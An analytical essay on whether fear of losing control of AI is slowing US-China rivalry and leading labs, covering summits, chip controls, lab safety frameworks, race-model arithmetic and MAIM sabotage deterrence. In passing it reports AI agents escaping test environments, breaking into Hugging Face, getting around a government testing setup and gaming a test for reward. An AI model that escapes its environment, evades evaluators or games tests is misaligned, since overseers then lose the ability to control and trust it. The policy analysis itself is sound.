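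Xi himself said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, and he repeated this at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November. The phrase is conveniently broad, since it could refer to an AI that nobody can switch off or to a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023.

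The regulators' requirements are more modest than their scenarios. In joint guidelines from May 2026, they tell developers of AI agents to get better at noticing, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions with the user. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, but they govern how agents behave in use and do not stop a company from building a more capable one. A Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

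Some Chinese officials worry more about American AI than about their own. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A government that fears a rival's AI has a reason to catch up, whether or not it believes AI could escape control.

On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, *Qiushi*, published an article on the risks of advanced AI. According to jacquesthibs, it warned that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

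The article is stronger evidence of leaders' views than an ordinary opinion piece, because an authoritative Party journal is unlikely to publish an idea that the leadership considers foolish. Still, some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article also does not call for slowing down, and some Chinese readers understand its key term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

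The article does count against one common criticism. In *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑*, published in October, Fang (2026), a well-known Chinese critic of pseudoscience, claimed that the Chinese authorities would not allow a debate about whether AI might wipe out humanity. The article, which raises that danger, appeared in the Party's own journal six weeks later. Fang may still be right that nobody in China can publicly demand a slowdown, which American company heads had just done.

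### Is China racing to superintelligence?

One reading is that China's government seems to want industry, customers and allies more than AI that could dominate the world. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about putting AI to use, and aims for new AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Superintelligence for all* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, sounds from its title like a call to race, but it presents AI agents as a way for poorer countries to overcome old digital divides. At the Shanghai conference in July, China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

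jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, this is an odd sort of reassurance. People who expect AI to level off near human ability see no decisive prize in going further, but they also see little danger that it will overpower them. They would build AGI without the fear that is supposed to hold them back, and if their expectation proved wrong, they might learn it from a system they could not stop.

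The other reading is that China is racing but says little about it, although its companies are fairly open. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap after Anthropic said its Mythos model was edging towards recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, had already described self-improving superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal. *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that leading institutions around the world are shifting their attention from AGI to superintelligence, but that many obstacles remain between the two.

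Fang describes a video of a conference at Tsinghua University in which a vice-dean from Peking University predicted that China would certainly beat the United States within three to five years. The vice-dean's first reason was that the central leadership could mobilise the whole nation. This is one academic's boast, and Fang wrote his essay to mock it, but it suggests that overtaking America is a respectable ambition in a way that slowing down is not.

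Beijing's silence about superintelligence doesn't show whether China is pursuing it. A government with no such plan would be quiet, but so might one that had a plan, because announcing it would bring tighter American chip controls. How China uses its scarce computing power would be more informative. A race to superintelligence would concentrate that power on a few enormous training runs and on automating research, while a policy of wide adoption would spread it across businesses, hospitals and phones.

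Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within a year or two would probably buy every chip it could, so the low orders suggest that China either isn't racing or expects a long race. Bessent was defending the chip restrictions, however, so he is not a neutral source.

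The two readings may describe different groups in China. Companies there are working openly towards AI that improves itself, while the central government's plan emphasises using AI. The government has not told the companies to stop. If one of them built self-improving AI and lost control of it, it would matter little whether Beijing had wanted superintelligence.

The choice of reading matters in Washington because a president who believed the first might hold back from building superintelligence, while one who believed the second would probably build it, even if both feared it equally.

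### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May they touched on guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the May meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

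Expectations were higher in September, but on the morning of the main talks Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reprints the post. A few hours later, Xi gave a different impression, saying the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), it was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

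Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results. One item set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. It also provided for a channel for the governments to communicate about AI incidents. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

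If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into an American network, Beijing could use the channel to explain quickly that it was an accident and not an attack. The Straits Times reports that escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and that in August the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around a British government institute's testing environment. But governments would use the channel after an escape, and it does not oblige either of them to prevent one. It also gives neither a way to check how close the other is to superintelligence, which is what two sides in a stag hunt most need to know.

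The two governments also described different dangers. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Misuse involves an AI that obeys the wrong person, so two governments could cooperate against it for years while both raced to build an AI that no one could control.

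The November meeting produced the most ambitious claims, and the two governments' accounts of it differed the most. Trump spoke of joint guardrails. Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, mentions neither point. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, as he had since July.

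An agreement on military decisions would build on Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it would do little about loss of control, because it restrains officials who might hand a decision to an AI, and an escaped AI could act without their approval. Both governments would also give up little by making the promise. Even the Soviet leaders who built Perimeter kept a person in the chain of command, though no treaty required it. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he urged American laboratories to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models.

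### Brakes for the other side

On 16 November, the day *Qiushi* published its warning, the US Commerce Department announced a new rule limiting China's access to advanced AI chips. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

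This may slow AI development. Unnamed sources told Singapore's Business Times in November that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas access entirely. The figure is a forecast, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a motive to exaggerate. But no statement, dialogue or summit has slowed development by a comparable amount.

The rule slows China to preserve the American lead, so it isn't evidence that Washington fears losing control of its own systems. Washington could in principle use part of that lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner recommended. But the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so, and Bessent described the lead itself as the best defence.

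The rule has also damaged trust. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the chip dispute remained unresolved after the talks. Beijing can now read any American proposal for a mutual pause as another way to hold China back.

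On 16 October China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, according to AsiaOne's October report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The restrictions would not stop Chinese companies from building the same technology at home as fast as they can.

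### What a real slowdown would look like

| | What leaders have said | What they have agreed or proposed | What they have done about speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI decides who wins; later, that it "may be too super" | A dialogue, an incident channel, "joint guardrails", and bills in Congress | Restricted China's chips, but not its own companies' progress |
| China | AI must always stay under human control | The same dialogue and channel, safety frameworks, and draft export controls | Set rules for agents in use, but no limit on capability |

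So far, concern about controlling AI has given the two governments more to discuss but hasn't changed how fast they let AI advance. Some observers expected no more than this. Before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan's *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) said that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but won't take aggressive action together because they value AI too much as a way to compete. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that the two leaders shouldn't be relied on to slow AI down, but that the possibility shouldn't be ruled out either.

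Talks sometimes lead to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and began negotiating over strategic weapons in 1969, but they didn't sign their first limits on those weapons until 1972, and both kept adding warheads in the meantime. In *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), analysts said the September agreements mattered because they created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. The groups might one day negotiate something stronger if they have as much time as the missile negotiators had.

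A slowdown in AI would not by itself show that fear had caused it. Most of the signs have another possible explanation.

| What observers might see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies release major models less often | They lack chips |
| American companies release major models less often | Money or electricity is short, research has become harder, or the companies are using new models internally |
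| A government blocks the release of a model | It fears hackers or terrorists |
| Both governments promise human control | The promise costs nothing |
| Both governments cap the computing power that companies may use to automate AI research, and let inspectors check | Little else, especially if the caps cost them money |

The clearest evidence that fear of losing control had slowed Washington would be a decision to stop American companies from building the most advanced AI they could while China was still behind, because competition could not explain it. For Beijing, it would be an order telling companies such as Zhipu and Tencent not to build fully self-training models, even if that left them further behind. A law allowing such decisions would be weaker evidence until a government used it against a project it wanted to succeed.

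## Why do AI companies that warn of losing control keep building?

Governments have mostly let AI companies set the pace of development. The heads of those companies know the technology far better than most politicians, and they would suffer too if an AI escaped. If fear of losing control restrains anyone, it should restrain them. So far it has led to some short pauses and many calls for a joint slowdown, but none of the leading companies has given up building more powerful AI.

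### What they said and what they did next

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given some of the highest estimates of the risk from AI. By June 2025 he had put the chance of superintelligence destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that he told a conference that September there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that could exploit security flaws nobody had noticed for nearly two decades. In June it disclosed that its AI was writing more than 80% of its code and called for a worldwide mechanism to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

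Sam Altman joked in 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*). He co-founded OpenAI that December. On 30 July 2026 he called the odds of extinction "very low" but wouldn't give a number, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the public to "the AGI era". That month Altman also said OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

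Elon Musk's estimate has ranged from 10% to 20%. In July 2025, after his company xAI released Grok 4, he said AI would most likely turn out well, but that if it didn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". In September 2026 he and Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Two days later, Fortune reported that Musk was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet.

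Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has avoided putting a number on the risk, but in July 2025 he called it non-zero and probably non-negligible. In September 2026 he said Amodei's plan pointed in the right direction, but in October he argued that regulating something people do not yet fully understand would do more harm than leaving it unregulated. By then he expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five at the start of the year, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026).

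These estimates don't all describe the same event. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, calls all such numbers gut feelings. Publicly stated estimates may also be too low. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said executives express more fear in private than in the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

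Even if they are only rough guesses, the higher risk estimates ought to deter companies from building. In the simple race model, a company that trusts its rivals to abstain should also abstain at a 25% risk of doom if doom is more than three times as bad as winning is good. Few people who value other people's lives would consider doom any less bad than that.

### OpenAI's pauses

The clearest case of fear slowing a company came after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI stopped training for two weeks, and on 26 August it reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was still on hold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that after an agent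 escaped a training environment in September, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

No rival had threatened OpenAI, so these pauses look like self-deterrence, though the company also had to protect its reputation and keep its agents out of other firms' networks. A company can evidently slow down alone for a few weeks, which qualifies the claim in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July petition signed by more than 1,200 AI company employees, that no laboratory can do so. But OpenAI stopped to repair its safeguards and then carry on, and it released Astra only days after reporting that its biggest training run was on hold.

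### Each founder distrusted the last

Fear of AI has slowed companies, but it has also led people to start them. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should therefore develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with several others, and later founders gave similar reasons for starting their own companies.

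| Company | Founded | Safety reason its founders gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | AI was coming anyway, and Google should not be the one to control it |
| Anthropic | 2021 | A careful company that succeeded commercially would make others compete on safety |
| xAI | 2023 | An AI that sought the truth would be safer than what OpenAI and Google were building |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | A company with no products to sell could put safety first |

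Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, started Safe Superintelligence. Musk founded xAI the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. His answer was a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. Anthropic may have raised standards at other companies, but it also gave them another strong competitor.

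In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start helping if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Several companies now expect AGI on about that schedule, and OpenAI is still competing with all of them. Under the promise, OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough. In a newer, vaguer statement of its principles, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will need to collaborate with other AGI projects before going further.

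### The arithmetic of "better us than them"

Suppose a founder thinks that her company would have a 20% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and her rival a 30% chance. Winning safely is worth 1 to her, and either company losing control is worth −9. The rival winning safely is worth 0, the same as nobody building.

| Who builds | Chance of doom | Value to the founder |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 |
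| Only the founder | 20% | −1 |
| Only the rival | 30% | −2.7 |
| Both, with an even chance of winning | 25% | −1.85 |

With no rival, the 20% risk is enough to stop her from building, because building is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9, or −1. If the rival is certain to build, she builds too, because joining the race leaves her with −1.85 and abstaining leaves her with −2.7. Joining is the better choice whenever she thinks he is more than 54% likely to build.

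The rival may believe instead that his company has the 20% risk and hers has the 30% risk. Both then build, each thinking that this makes the world safer, and at least one is wrong.

Her company may also speed up the race. If this adds more than 5 percentage points to each company's risk, the chance of doom rises above the 30% she was trying to reduce. She also wants to win, so she would still join if the increase were less than about 9 points. The table also assumes that only the winner's AI can escape. If both companies finish and either AI could escape independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%.

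A safer company reduces the danger only if it replaces a more dangerous one without speeding up that rival's work much. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all still building, which suggests that the newer companies have mostly joined the older ones rather than replaced them.

A founder doesn't need an extreme opinion of herself to reason this way. In the example, a gap of ten points is enough. According to Fortune (2025), Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, reportedly claimed that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely, and Amodei called that an "outrageous lie."

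The argument also depends on the belief that somebody will build superintelligence no matter what. OpenAI argued in 2023 that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. A founder who agrees has little reason to try to keep everyone from building it, even though nobody building it is the best outcome in the table.

### Do they expect to solve control in time?

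Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% still sees a 75% chance of success. Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that people could learn through science to control AI properly if they worked together. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. If every company relies on that, people may not act until very late.

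A confident company can also justify building models as a way to learn from them. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can now learn enough from models that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

This explanation has weakened during 2026. Amodei now worries that AI is speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet. Outlook Business reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment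 science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. These doubts have stopped no more than a few training runs, which suggests that confidence is not the main reason companies keep building.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

A purely selfish founder who thinks his own death is four times as bad as success is good would accept up to a 20% chance of dying, even if he had no rival. The other 8 billion people would face the same risk for a much smaller share of the reward. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and who probably see an enormous personal reward in continuing.

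The reward for building AI can also be medical. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could save half of them, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of the people now alive, on average. By this reckoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.4 points. The hope of cures is still a good reason to build AI eventually, but it does little to justify hurrying if Amodei is right about what researchers could do with the extra time.

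Investors also put pressure on these companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that having a few companies race for customers and investors' cash is likely to lead to the worst possible outcomes. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports Altman saying that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to stop development, and that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public before 2027. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, six weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown.

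Nobody has yet tested Altman's promise with a long pause. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed him, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. The board hadn't accused him of building something dangerous, but a board that tried to stop development because it was dangerous could meet the same resistance. Investors help explain why the companies move fast more than why they exist, since OpenAI began as a non-profit.

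A few people in the industry would accept AI taking humanity's place. Musk has said that he helped to found OpenAI partly because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, dismissed his fears and called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans. Page's view doesn't seem to motivate OpenAI's leaders. In November 2026 Altman said that he and Brockman both considered handing control to AI a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Altman also worries that one person or company could use a powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to Scribner's *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (2026). A founder with that fear has a reason to build even if he thinks his rivals' systems are perfectly controllable.

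### Promises that depend on rivals

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model with those abilities will need. Some frameworks make an exception for competition.

| Company | What it may do if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
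| Google DeepMind, since February 2025 | Decide whether to follow its own protocols partly according to whether others adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Lower its required safeguards if a less careful rival reaches a dangerous level of ability or is about to |

OpenAI can make its adjustment only if it confirms that the danger has really changed, announces the adjustment publicly and judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic justified its exception by saying that its own contribution to the risk would be small once somebody else had created the danger.

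That reasoning is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can already get help from one company's model gains little from a second, but each poorly guarded system adds another chance of escape. Suppose a rival's AI has a 10% chance of escaping. If a careful company responds by letting its own risk rise from 2% to 10%, the chance that at least one system escapes rises from about 12% to 19%.

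Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. The company now promises to delay development only if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's result that only the leader can make everyone safer by slowing down.

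By September both conditions were arguably true. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning, and Amodei was warning of catastrophic damage. Yet Anthropic committed to taking only one step in Amodei's plan alone, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. It has since let in six staff from the evaluation group METR. Limits on speed would require other companies to join, and Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic said it would expect these figures to shift if laboratories coordinated, which suggests it had not already slowed to the pace it was recommending.

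### The story of a race with China

Companies can also point to a foreign rival when they argue against limits. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that senators and witnesses, including Altman, often presented American AI as an expression of American values. In May 2023, Altman asked Congress for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later, at a hearing on winning the AI race, he said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership.

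Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, as concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They warn that the story could come true, because China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans say it already is. They also note that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

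Some Chinese companies openly say they want self-improving AI, so the American executives who worry about them have a real rival. But it is a mistake to treat the Chinese government's intentions as settled. In the worked example, the founder would build if she thought her rival was 60% likely to build, but not at 40%. An industry that overestimates a rival's determination can therefore start a race that an accurate estimate would have prevented.

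The same executives have begun to argue for cooperation. Altman said in September 2026 that the United States and China should agree on safety rules even while they compete. Amodei's plan also ends with global coordination, but only to the extent that governments can verify compliance.

### Companies that dismiss the danger

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, says that any estimate of the probability of doom is a wild guess and that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. It is easy to see why a company would build if its head thinks this. Such companies still affect the ones that do worry, because each one worsens the unilateralist's curse and so strengthens the "better us than them" argument for building.

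If a warning slows only the companies that were already careful, people who doubt the danger, such as Yann LeCun, will build a larger share of advanced AI. This helps explain why the executives who fear losing control now mostly ask for limits that would apply to everyone.

### A limit on how clever AI may become

In late November 2026, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the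 same. They also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Their proposal would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argue that laboratories must all follow the same rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind.

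They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model's loss on each piece of text is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the right piece a 1 in 10 chance would have a perplexity of 10, and raising that chance to 1 in 5 would lower the perplexity to 5. Lower scores are better, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

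Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, because he thinks companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he argued that a limit shouldn't be based on loss alone. Loss is measured after a model's first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in ability. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That would be undesirable, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test.

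An agreed numerical limit could still help, because it would give companies a definite line to respect. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players cooperated when they knew exactly where disaster began and failed to when they did not. But nobody knows whether an AI system could escape before reaching the limit.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the companies later set a numerical limit and let outsiders check that they respect it. Until they do, a company can endorse the proposal without delaying any of its models.

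## Can fear of losing control help stop the spread of dangerous AI?

A government that believes nobody can control superintelligence has a good reason not to build one. But if a rival disagrees, builds one and loses control of it, both countries are ruined. The same fear therefore also gives the government a reason to stop other countries' projects.

The simple race model shows roughly how strong this reason is. Suppose winning has a value of 1, losing to a rival has a value of -1, and doom has a value of -9.

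| Chance that the winner loses control | Value of building alone | Value of stopping a rival from building alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.8 |
| 50% | −4 | 5 |
| 100% | −9 | 9 |

A state that puts the danger at 10% gains nothing by building advanced AI, but it values stopping its rival almost twice as much as a state that sees no danger. The fear that makes a government cautious about building AI could therefore also make it more aggressive toward its rivals.

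### A threat to sabotage the winner

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, states deter each other's bids for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them. The reasoning has five steps:

1. A rival that controlled a superintelligence could quickly invent weapons that would let it dominate everyone else, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents.
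2. A rival that lost control of one would endanger every country, including its own.
3. Other states' survival is at risk in both cases, so they cannot afford to wait and see which happens.
4. They can disrupt the project before it succeeds, because it depends on enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips.
5. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

Because of the third step, MAIM does not require anyone to settle how hard control is. American officials can support the same threat whether they think China would control its superintelligence or think nobody could. But fear of losing control could lead more countries to support the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even a racing state's allies would be alarmed. Britain, for example, would have good reason to fear that the United States might lose control of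 its AI, even though it has little reason to fear an American victory.

The threat escalates in steps. Intelligence agencies begin by spying on the rival's laboratories, which they would probably do anyway. The next steps are covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, and then open cyberattacks. After that come physical attacks on data centres and, finally, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival chances to back down.

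For this to work, states must be able to see what their rivals are doing. One development Hendrycks thinks states should deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without people. He expects a recursion to last months and be noticeable from outside. The rival must also know roughly what would provoke an attack, and its project must remain vulnerable to one. MAIM's proponents therefore advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that others see it as a drastic escalation.

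*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that threats or sabotage will keep the US from building superintelligence alone, because the US will back down rather than risk a world war with China. The recommendation is to encourage a world where both countries advance slowly together under that threat. Someone could accept the forecast and still think it reckless to encourage the threats.

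### Can anyone see the line, and would sabotage hold it?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests the MAIM proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence. A threat works only if the rival cannot reach its goal without crossing a clear line that others can monitor. The rival must believe that others are able and willing to respond, and that the harm from their response would outweigh the value of the goal. It must also care about being harmed. Abecassis thinks MAIM draws its line in the wrong place, though he does not oppose coercion in principle.

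Fully automated research is a very late stage to react, and companies can approach it in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and it is hard to say what percentage should have triggered a reaction. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can improve considerably after its main training. A foreign government has to rely on spies to judge all this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage will give states leverage to demand inspections, but Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

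Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to act. Gan's scenario, described earlier, allows 18 months. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. But such an attack is easier to detect than a recursion. A country knows when its power grid has gone down, while a recursion takes place inside a data centre, where automated research may look much like any other computing.

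Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier copy of a spoiled model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. He recognises that this is a small sample.

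Delay can still be very valuable. If each attack destroys two months of work and the attacker manages one every three months, a project that should take one year takes three. Tegmark would want to use the two extra years for work on control. If Aguirre is right that control is impossible, the delay only postpones the disaster unless a lasting agreement follows. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM similarly, as a way to hold off dangerous projects for some years until states can build a more stable system.

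### How fear changes the threat

Several political scientists at RAND, including Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, think that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Each would also have a reason to hurry, because a state that finished first could prevent the attack altogether. Meanwhile, each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia".

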